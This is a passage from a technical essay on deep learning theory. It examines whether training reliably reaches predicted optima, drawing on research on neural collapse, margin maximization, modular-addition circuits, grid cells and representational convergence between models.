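The best evidence that training can reach a predicted optimum from almost any start concerns the tight clusters, one for each class, that often form in a network's last layer. In a network that classifies pictures, this layer receives a list of numbers for each picture, called its *features*, and the features of pictures in the same class cluster together. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported a pattern they called *neural collapse*. When training continues after the network has classified every training picture correctly, the clusters keep tightening. The class averages become equally far from their common center and equally far from each other, and the last layer's weights for each class line up with the direction from that center to the class's average.

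The angle between the averages follows from the symmetry. Suppose that *K* averages have length 1 and sum to zero, and that every pair has the same cosine *c*. The squared length of the sum is then

*K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0,

so *c* = −1/(*K* − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Ten classes have a cosine of −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and no ten directions can all be further apart than that. The general name for this shape is a regular *simplex*.

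It is hard to prove that a whole network will reach this shape, so theorists often study a simpler model. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Dustin Mixon and others, 2020) introduced it. The model leaves out every layer before the last and lets training adjust each picture's features directly, as if they were weights. The justification is that a large enough network could give any picture any features.

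*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) analyzed this model with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on both the weights and the features. If every class has the same number of pictures and there are more features than classes, only collapsed solutions have the lowest possible loss, and every local minimum is global. At any other point where the slopes are all zero, the loss curves downward in at least one direction, so gradient descent from random weights almost never ends there.

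This is very close to what Sober called a global equilibrium. If every weight and feature starts at exactly zero, training stays there, as in the two-layer linear network, but starting with small random weights avoids this.

The theorem determines the shape of the simplex but not its orientation. Rotating the features and the last layer's weights together leaves the loss unchanged, so the direction that represents a class such as cats depends on where training starts.

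Zhu and colleagues also trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on handwritten digits and small photographs. All three training methods produced collapse, and they concluded that the collapse was due more to the loss and the size of the network than to the training method. But their proof doesn't cover ResNet18. In a real network, training can change one picture's features only by changing weights that affect other pictures too, so it could fail to reach the simplex for reasons that the model in their proof leaves out.

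### When collapse is not the optimum

The theorem also depends on having only one layer after the adjustable features. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied models with several layers, a penalty on each, and ReLU activations between them. They proved that collapse does not have the lowest loss when there are three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and six classes.

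*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) proves a similar result for cross-entropy and linear layers by comparing collapse with an arrangement that pairs the classes and gives each pair its own axis, with one class at each end. For ten classes, this arrangement needs only five dimensions, while the simplex formed by collapse needs nine.

We can compare the weights that the two arrangements need. As in the two-layer linear network, the model builds its scores from patterns of different strengths. The cheapest way to give a pattern strength *s* through *n* matrices in a row, counting the features as one of them, is for each matrix to contribute *s*^(1/*n*). This adds *s*^(2/*n*) to the sum of squared weights in each matrix. With ten classes and one example of each, a smallest margin of 1 requires nine patterns of strength 1 for the simplex, or five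 of strength 2 for the pairs. The sum of squares per matrix is therefore 9 for the simplex and

5 × 2^(2/*n*)

for the pairs. With two matrices the pairs need 10, so the simplex is better. With three they need only 7.9.

With many more layers, even five dimensions are too many. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved that as the number of layers grows without limit, the best arrangement spaces the classes evenly around a circle, at least among arrangements that meet certain symmetry conditions. For ten classes, this takes two patterns with a strength of about 26. The table gives the sum of squares per matrix for all three arrangements, though others may need even less:

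| Matrices in a row | Simplex | Five pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Súkeník and colleagues proved that giving every picture in a class the same last-layer features is still optimal in deeper models, and all their runs ended with such features. Depth does change the best spacing between classes, so the optimum in these models can explain why the clusters are tight but not why they are evenly spaced.

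Gradient descent sometimes finds arrangements with a lower loss than collapse. In a four-layer model with ten classes, for example, it used between five and eight dimensions in the middle layers instead of ten. But wide models often ended in collapse, with a higher loss than narrower ones, so the optimum can't explain why they collapsed.

Modern networks often have *residual connections*, where each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025), these connections make collapse optimal again. A residual block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, so a task can be spread over many blocks that each need only small weights. For example, when *L* is large, *L* blocks that each multiply a number by 1 + 1/*L* together multiply it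 by about 2.7. Each block's weight is only 1/*L*, so the squared weights add up to *L* × (1/*L*)² = 1/*L*, which approaches zero as *L* grows. The remaining loss comes mainly from the last layer, as in the model with unconstrained features.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' proof, this one covers whole networks and real training data. For networks with a single weight matrix in each block's main part, every global optimum is approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth. The proof doesn't show that training reaches a global optimum. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, five random seeds and 5,000 passes through the data, collapse increased with depth, as we would expect if training came close to one.

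### How training can miss the optimum

Garrod and Keating's results suggest two reasons why a wide network without residual connections might collapse even though another arrangement has a lower loss. First, they showed that when regularization is weak, there are collapsed solutions from which the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, they found that in wide networks, the set of weights that produce collapse has more dimensions than the set for any lower-dimensional arrangement, and suggested that training is therefore more likely to end in collapse. The second argument is rough, as they acknowledge, since a set of solutions with more dimensions isn't necessarily reached from more starting points.

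Garrod and colleagues examined the course of training instead, using linear layers, no regularization and special starting weights that make the equations solvable. While the strength *a* of a pattern is small, it grows approximately as

d*a*/d*t* = *a*^(2*L*/(*L*+1)) × (1 − *a*),

where *L* is the number of layers after the features. With one layer, the exponent is 1, and the last factor lets weaker patterns catch up. With two layers, the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern eight times as strong as another grows at about twice the percentage rate. The strong patterns pull ahead, and the network may end up using only a few of them.

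The simplex requires equal strengths. In a deep network, small differences between the patterns at first tend to widen. Only after the strengths add up to more than

(*K* − 1)(*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1)

does the simplex become stable, and by then the network may be heading for another arrangement. For 16 classes, the threshold is 5 with two layers and about 12 with ten.

Width has the opposite effect. In a wide network, so many random weights contribute to each pattern that their differences nearly average out. Garrod and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width and very small initial weights, the scores first move exactly toward the simplex. The strengths therefore start growing almost equally, and the network can pass the threshold before they differ much. In experiments with image networks, adding layers lowered the number of dimensions the network used, and making those layers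 wider generally raised it.

Collapse in a deep, wide network may be a local equilibrium whose basin contains nearly all the random initializations that engineers use. To explain it, we would have to say that the patterns started with nearly equal strengths, but we would not need to give the initial weights. If the equilibrium were global, we would not need to mention the starting strengths either. The explanation would also fail for a network that someone deliberately started with unequal strengths.

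The training method can also matter. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks and found that AdamW did not lead to collapse, while Adam, a closely related method, often did. Adam adds the slope of the penalty to the slope of the error, then rescales the total separately for each weight. AdamW rescales only the slope of the error and shrinks the weights in a separate step. AdamW therefore needn't settle where the two slopes cancel, as they do at the minimum in Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

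AdamW produced parts of the pattern. In the AdamW run where the class averages aligned best with the last-layer weights, the classes were about as evenly spaced as in the best-aligned runs with other methods, but the alignment was much worse. When Zhao and colleagues gradually changed AdamW into Adam, the collapse became stronger while accuracy on new pictures stayed about the same.

### Gradient descent and the margin

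Training without regularization can also favor large margins. Lyu and Li proved this for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant. Morwani and colleagues' network is homogeneous.

The weights keep growing after the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li showed that from then on the margin, measured after rescaling the weights to a standard size, tends to rise, and a slightly smoothed version of it never falls. The proportions among the weights approach a *stationary point*, where no small change improves the margin to first order. The highest point of a landscape is stationary, but so are the top of a lower hill and the middle of a mountain pass.

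Whether the stationary point is the optimum depends on the architecture. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the largest possible margin when separating two classes. For two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a dataset on which random initialization has a fixed chance of leading to a point that isn't even a local optimum.

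Gradient descent can miss the predicted optimum from some starting points. Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons has to give a positive score to the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). If the first neuron starts out active on both inputs and the second on neither, the second gets no gradient and never changes. The first must then handle both inputs, and to give each a score of 1, the squares of its weights must add up to at least 8. If each neuron handled one input, the total could be as low as about 3.9. Training therefore reaches only about half the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, however long it runs.

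Even training that is heading for the optimum may take too long to reach it. The distance from the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*, so halving it can mean squaring the number of steps *t*, for example from a thousand to a million. Lyu and Li trained an image network on handwritten digits with a constant step size, and its margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, they obtained a margin several times larger in the same number of passes. A theorem about the limit may therefore explain little about a network trained for an ordinary length of time.

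### Lazy and rich training

The size of the initial weights can determine how much of its starting state a trained network keeps. In the *lazy* regime, the weights hardly move, because tiny changes to many of them, or to weights with a large effect on the output, are enough to fit the data. The network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and training ends near the start, as it did for *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. In the *rich* regime, which usually requires small initial weights, the weights move far enough to form new features. The experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows both regimes in the same network, using output constants of 0.1 and 30.

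Suppose two weights, *u* and *v*, must have a product of 2, as in a linear network with two layers and one pattern. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps *u*² − *v*² constant. If training starts at (0.1, 0.05), it ends at about (1.416, 1.413), and if it starts at (0.05, 0.1), the final values are swapped. Either way, both weights end up close to √2, the solution with the smallest weights. If training starts at (10, 0.1), it ends at about (10.002, 0.2), so the first weight barely moves from its initial value.

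The optimum therefore predicts the final weights better when the initial weights are small than when they are large. But small initial weights don't guarantee the predicted optimum. Training from (−0.1, −0.05) leads to weights near −√2 instead, which are just as good. In Garrod and colleagues' deep networks, strong patterns outgrow weak ones when the weights are small. The overall size of the initial weights may then stop mattering, while the ratios between patterns matter more.

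Very wide networks can also train lazily. Lyu and Li cite proofs that, with suitable initialization, such networks behave like linear models and end at a global minimum of the loss near their starting point. But there may be many global minima, so the starting point may still affect which one training reaches. Zhu and colleagues object that the theory of lazy training requires much wider networks than engineers use, so it may not describe practical networks well.

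Regularization should slowly weaken the influence of large initial weights. In the example with *u* and *v*, a penalty of (λ/2)(*u*² + *v*²) makes *u*² − *v*² shrink in proportion to exp(−2λ*t*), so both weights eventually come close to √2. In a larger network, the same penalty might lead to a local optimum instead.

### Testing a particular network

No existing theorem settles the question for most practical networks, but experiments can limit how many starts could plausibly lead elsewhere. An obvious test is to repeat training from many random seeds. Five runs that all reach the predicted optimum are weak evidence, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level up to 45 percent of starts could still lead elsewhere. With 300 such runs, the limit falls to about 1 percent. These limits apply only to the kind of initialization tested, so the experimenter should also vary the size of the initial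 weights and include some awkward starts, such as patterns with very unequal strengths.

Training for longer helps show whether a run has settled or is still changing slowly. Researchers need to keep measuring the predicted structure as well as the loss. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, two runs that differed only in *momentum*, the extent to which each step continues the previous ones, reached almost exactly the same training loss but showed quite different degrees of collapse.

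We can also measure how far the trained network is from the optimum, as Morwani and colleagues did by comparing its margin with the largest possible one. If nobody has calculated the optimum, finding any better solution shows that the network hasn't reached it. The loss alone can be a poor measure, because with very weak regularization a collapsed network's loss is almost the lowest possible. The margins can still differ when the weights are scaled to a standard size. With three matrices and ten classes, for example, the arrangement in pairs has a margin about 21 percent larger than the simplex for the same total of squared weights. If hundreds of varied runs all ended at the simplex, we could explain the result as an equilibrium that training reliably reaches, but not as the optimum.

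## Does one objective lead to one circuit?

Even if hundreds of runs all ended at the simplex, the simplexes would point in different directions, so we can call them the same outcome only if we ignore their orientation. Anyone who trains several networks on one task and compares their circuits must also choose which differences to ignore.

Some differences between circuits are easy to ignore. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network still computes the same thing, so no loss function can determine which neuron performs which function. In *MINAR* (2026), for example, networks learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes by repeatedly updating each place's distance using its neighbors' distances. The circuits from five initializations worked identically but consisted of different neurons. Other differences make it less clear that the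 task explains the circuit.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and described two methods the transformers learned. Both place the numbers on circles. The *Clock*, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds the two numbers' angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The *Pizza* instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle.

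A clock face shows why a midpoint is enough. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 1.5. So does the midpoint between 0 and 3, though it is closer to the center. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 7.5, and 7 + 8 is also 3 on a twelve-hour clock. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on one line through the center, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on, not which side of the center it is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

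At frequency *k*, the Pizza's score for answer *c* is approximately

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

The Pizza's weakness is the first factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, which the Clock's score lacks. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the center, although their sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but at *k* = 1 the factor for numbers 29 apart is only 0.03. With one circle, a Pizza network got 33 percent of its answers right. Using several frequencies helps because different pairs are nearly opposite at each frequency.

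Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. They measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. They also checked whether nudging the first number's position changes the scores in the same way as nudging the second's. The average similarity was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network.

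The main difference between the two networks was that the Pizza network had constant attention, while the Clock network could learn its attention weights. To study networks in between, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock.

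An optimality theorist could accept all this. The networks differed even though they had the same task, so their best circuits may have differed too. The Clock may be best where multiplication is easy, and the Pizza where it isn't. But Zhong and colleagues didn't calculate the best circuit for either kind of network, so this is a guess based on which circuits appeared.

Some of the structure Zhong and colleagues found may be left over from training. Their Pizza network had three additional circles that worked best on the pairs the main three handled badly. They conjecture that the extra three helped early in training and that regularization later made them nearly redundant. The extra circles were still of some use, since the network reached 100 percent accuracy with all six but not with the main three alone.

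### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that we can identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.

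A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but combining frequencies works in a similar, approximate way. A neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle at its frequency. Those answers are scattered at another frequency, so combining a few frequencies leaves only one answer that fits them all. By the paper's theorem, five frequencies chosen at random modulo 59 have at least a 90 percent chance of making the right answer's score exceed every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. Nine are enough modulo 5,900. The algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, but many different sets work.

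The paper also identifies what makes networks use so few frequencies. One-layer networks that receive each number as a one-hot vector learn all the frequencies, as in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. Networks with a second layer, or with number representations learned during training, learn only a handful, and it is still an open question why.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. If each neuron responds to the two numbers with the same phase, these inputs form a flat disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a *torus*, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions. The inputs formed discs in networks with constant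 attention, in networks with learned attention, and in a Clock network that the team downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection.

This shows that the two methods are more alike than they first appeared. They may still differ at some stages, because networks that form a disc at one stage can do different calculations afterward, and Zhong and colleagues' scores of 0.17 and 0.85 describe the networks' outputs. Both kinds of network put numbers on circles and combine evidence from a few frequencies. They vary in which frequencies they use, which may depend on the initialization, and in how strongly the final scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

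*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on networks trained to combine other operations, such as permutations. In that work, the networks always used the same general method, but the irreducible representations they used varied with the random seed. However, another group analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and described an entirely different method. Any judgment about whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how well researchers have understood each of them.

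### Grid cells

Mammals have *grid cells*, neurons that fire when the animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice covering the space around it. In 2018 and 2019, several groups reported similar units in recurrent networks trained on *path integration*, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. A paper in *Nature* concluded that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical account of why.

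Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks to track a path through a simulated square 2.2 meters wide. They varied the architecture, the activation, the training method, the random seed and how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimeters, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing. Most of the networks learned to track their position, but few had any unit above the grid-cell threshold.

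The form of the output mattered most. Some networks were trained to output coordinates, and others the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds near one location. Grids appeared reliably only when each place cell's activity was a narrow bump minus a wider one, scaled in a particular way. They didn't develop in networks trained on coordinates or on place cells whose activity was a simple bump.

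Sorscher and colleagues' theory helps explain this. It treats training as amplifying the waves that are strongest in the target outputs. In one dimension, for bumps with heights α₁ and α₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, the strength of a wave with *k* radians per centimeter is proportional to

α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²*k*²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²*k*²/2).

With a single bump, the strength is largest at *k* = 0, which means no pattern. Subtracting a wider bump weakens the longest waves. If the widths are 12 and 24 centimeters and the narrow bump is twice as high, the strength at *k* = 0 is zero and the strongest wave repeats every 78 centimeters. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. The grid spacing in the trained networks also followed the width the researchers chose. Real brains have several grid spacings at once, but the networks nearly always had only one.

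Yet the theory's conditions weren't enough to produce grids. For one type of target, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of settings where the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the best targets, and two runs that differed from it only in random seed did not. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several peaks of different widths, as real place cells have, the grids disappeared, but the networks tracked position just as well.

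*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) discusses a published reply by Sorscher and colleagues. According to the paper, the reply argued that the theory already covered these results, that grids are robust to changes in the place cells' width, and that even simple bumps can produce grids with suitable settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that Sorscher and colleagues had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimeters, and that grids appeared and disappeared over the range from 8 to 20. The new code for simple bumps produced square lattices and relied on *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. With little or no dropout, or with a different training method, the lattices vanished but the tracking remained good.

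The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, which presents a later version of Sorscher, Mel and colleagues' theory, sets out to explain when networks develop hexagonal grids as well as why. Its claim is conditional, like Fisher's argument on Sober's reading, so the failure of most targets to produce grids doesn't refute it. The failures within the range the theory permits are more damaging. The results also count against the simpler claim that made the early papers interesting, that an animal or network will develop grid cells if it needs to know where it is.

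Many different loss functions can express the task "track your position", and someone interested only in navigation might not notice how they differ. One could read position from the activity of all the successful networks, but the firing patterns of individual units varied with the targets and sometimes with the seed. Schaeffer and colleagues think we should generally expect this. A task may force a network to represent some quantity, but there are many ways to spread that quantity over thousands of neurons.

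### The same picture from different parts

The grid-cell networks had somewhat different targets. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar and others, compares networks with the same output. Each network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its color. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones from the networks that drew them. Kumar and his coauthors trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures, including one of a skull.

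The two networks produced nearly the same image, but their internal representations were very different. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open and close the skull's mouth and leave the rest recognizable, whereas changing one in the trained network tended to distort several features at once. The paper calls this disorganization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one thing in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be separate affect each other.

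Two networks could draw identical pictures of a symmetrical face using different circuits. One could compute the distance from the center line and use it to draw both eyes, while the other draws each eye separately. Any loss that depends only on the picture is equal for both networks, so it can't explain why a network has one circuit rather than the other. A penalty on large weights might favor one circuit, but adding it would change the objective.

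The comparison has weaknesses as evidence about training methods. At each step, the visitors chose a picture that could be varied into something else they liked, and they weren't trying to draw a skull. That process may favor networks whose parts can change independently, whereas training a network to reproduce one fixed picture doesn't. The two networks therefore had different objectives, even though their final output was the same. There are also few examples, and they come from pictures that people had found appealing. It's unclear whether large models are fractured in this sense, since they learn from many examples and a separate mechanism for each would be inefficient.

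Even so, the case shows that a network's output may reveal little about its internal structure. The evolved and trained networks produced the same picture but divided it into parts differently, and the difference became visible only when someone changed the weights.

### Two training methods from the same start

In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (November 2026) compared two optimizers while keeping the objective and initialization fixed. They divided each set of 1,024 photographs of birds and cats into 256 groups of four. The only training labels were the number of cats in each group, which was always one, two or three. They trained one copy of each of 32 initial networks with SGD (ordinary gradient descent on small batches) and another with Adam, using the same batches for both.

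A group with one cat has four possible labelings and a group with two has six, so about 10¹⁶⁹ labelings of the full set fit all the counts. Networks trained with Adam learned a labeling that fit all the counts in all 32 runs, and those trained with SGD did so in 28. In each of the 28 pairs where both succeeded, the two networks disagreed on some photographs, with a median of 90 out of 1,024. On new photographs, their accuracy differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points.

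Gao and Jiang compared their networks' labels rather than their circuits, so they didn't show that two networks can give identical answers by different mechanisms. Their networks counted the same number of cats in every training group but differed in which animals they labelled as cats. The objective explains why a network counted two cats in a particular group, but not why it picked the first and third photographs rather than the second and fourth. Explaining that requires mentioning the training method.

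A smaller experiment tested how long the choice of training method continues to matter. Most of the network was kept fixed, and only the last layer was trained, using four methods that scaled the updates differently. From each of 24 starting points, the four methods produced four different labelings of the same 24 photographs. But once the network gave a probability above one half to meeting all the counts, switching methods did not change any label in 288 attempts.

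Suppose the network is exactly undecided about one photograph. Whatever the other labels are, at most one label for this photograph gives the right count, so the probability of meeting all the counts is at most one half. Training would have to pass through such a state to change a label. If the steps are small enough, training only raises the probability, so no label can change once the probability is above one half. To explain the labels, we need to know the method used before that point, but not the method used after it.

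Even an objective with only one perfect solution can lead to two outcomes. In another experiment, Gao and Jiang trained networks on counts for pairs of photographs, chosen so that only the true labels fitted every count. Pairs containing one bird and one cat also fit the reversed labels, so they can reinforce a network's initial tendency to reverse the labels. When these pairs had 98 percent of the weight in the loss, 25 of 96 runs ended with every label reversed, and the rest got every label right. At 90 percent, all 96 runs got every label right.

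### How coarse a description can be

The measured similarity of two circuits can also depend on a threshold that the researcher picks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were always right. To measure each network's circuit, they copied the activity of a few units from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the network then answered as if it had received the first input. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90 percent of the time. The size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

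They made a similar measurement on five small language models that differed only in their random seeds. When a circuit had to work at least 90 percent of the time, every model needed two *attention heads*, the units that move information between words. At 95 percent, some needed two and others three. A set of heads that works 94 percent of the time counts as a circuit at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. So whether training "always gives the same circuit" can depend on the threshold, even for the same models.

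One could always defend an optimality claim by describing the circuits coarsely enough that they agree. All 30 parity networks "track parity", for example, but that only describes the behavior that training rewarded. If they have nothing else in common, the objective explains their behavior but nothing about their circuits.

A description meant to cover all networks has to rule out some other mechanism that would have worked. The account based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem does this, since it rules out adding by looking up sums in a stored table. It could also have failed when neurons were replaced with the waves it describes, but the networks stayed fully accurate across much of the range of settings tried. However, Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones, met a strict standard for circles. Some of the others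 arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Anyone who says that all networks add in the same way has to show that the description covers these too, or limit the claim to networks with circles.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come closer to making their claim too hard to refute. One of their architectures formed a torus instead of a disc. They count both as the same family of shapes because projecting the torus in the right direction gives the disc, and they suggest that networks may always learn a universal shape or a projection of it. But a line segment is also a projection of a torus, so the claim rules out less than it seems to. Their more specific prediction, that the first layer forms either a disc or a torus, is easier to refute and therefore more informative.

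Morwani and colleagues derived a circuit with every frequency. Their theorem doesn't cover a circuit with five frequencies, even if both are described as "made of waves". That broader description may be true of both, but it would need its own derivation.

An explanation can legitimately leave out a difference when the derivation already implies that the difference doesn't affect the objective. Examples are which neuron has which frequency and which way the simplex points. In those cases, we know from the theory in advance what it won't explain. Many labelings also fit Gao and Jiang's counts equally well, but there the omission matters more. A network that has mistaken some birds for cats will make more mistakes on new photographs, and the objective can't explain which mistakes it makes.

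## Do networks that learn alike form a universality class?

Networks can resemble one another even when they differ in task, design and training data. Vision models with different designs, for example, contain "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns. Researchers call this resemblance universality. Physicists use the word in a more specific sense, for what water and magnets have in common.

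In interpretability research, universality means that similar features or circuits recur in separately trained networks, which researchers can check by comparing the networks. In physics, systems belong to the same universality class if their descriptions approach the same fixed point under renormalization, and similar measurements aren't enough to show this. Batterman argues that showing it explains why the systems behave alike, because it shows that their differences don't matter. Features can therefore recur across networks that nobody has shown to form a universality class, and in that case the recurrence still needs explaining.

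### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for that input. We can think of the list as a point in space, where inputs the network treats as similar lie close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, which correspond here to pictures and sentences.

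To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others nearest to it in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbors that match:

score = average of (number of shared neighbors)/10.

Unrelated models would score about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. Their case rests more on agreement increasing with ability. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher with vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

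### How much the models share

Some of the trend could come from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare all the similarities between inputs at once, and their chance level rises with the length of the list of numbers each model uses to represent an input. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, while two with 40 have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to match by accident.

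Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and recomputing the best match each time. If shuffled captions rarely score above 0.4, an observed score of 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.7 becomes 0.5. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close together but not on their overall arrangement.

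Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the second half of this conclusion. For one family of language models, calibration turned a rising CKA trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges, but the trend in shared neighbors doesn't depend on the answer.

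A more serious problem is that a picture's ten nearest neighbors among only 1,024 pictures are not very close to it. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car picture may be any other car. With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million picture-caption pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbor for every twelve pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

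The score hardly changes if the neighborhood grows with the collection so that it always includes the nearest 1 percent. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, since ten neighbors in a larger collection cover a shorter distance. This seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. At short distances, models of the same kind still agree, but vision models mostly don't agree with language models. The two kinds share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

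Models can also agree about which inputs are neighbors without agreeing about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models by giving less credit for a shared neighbor when its distance differed between the models. Under the loosest rule, which reduced the credit to 0.91 for a 10 percent difference in distance, the calibrated scores kept 86 percent of their original value. They kept 39 percent when the same difference reduced the credit to 0.39, and 6 percent when it left almost no credit. Stricter rules were bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with capability, so more capable models agreed more about neighbors but not much more about distances.

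You and colleagues also looked for agreement across the whole collection, using the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Models increasingly shared these links too. But such a network always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and according to Shi and colleagues, these links make up about 88 percent of those the models share. This result therefore mostly repeats the earlier one about neighbors.

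The trend may also be leveling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. But the trend partly continued on the kinds of language test that Huh and colleagues had used.

### Universality classes of activation functions

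Researchers in one part of neural network theory use "universality class" in nearly the physicist's sense. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) sort activation functions by what happens to a signal as it passes through the layers of an untrained network.

In a very wide layer with random weights, the total that a neuron feeds into its activation combines many independent contributions. Like the sums of bets and waits, it therefore follows a bell curve around zero, whatever finite-variance distribution the weights came from. The variance of the total, *K*, then describes the strength of the signal. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, give the rule that takes it from layer *l* to the next:

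*K*(*l*+1) = *C*w *g*(*K*(*l*)) + *C*b.

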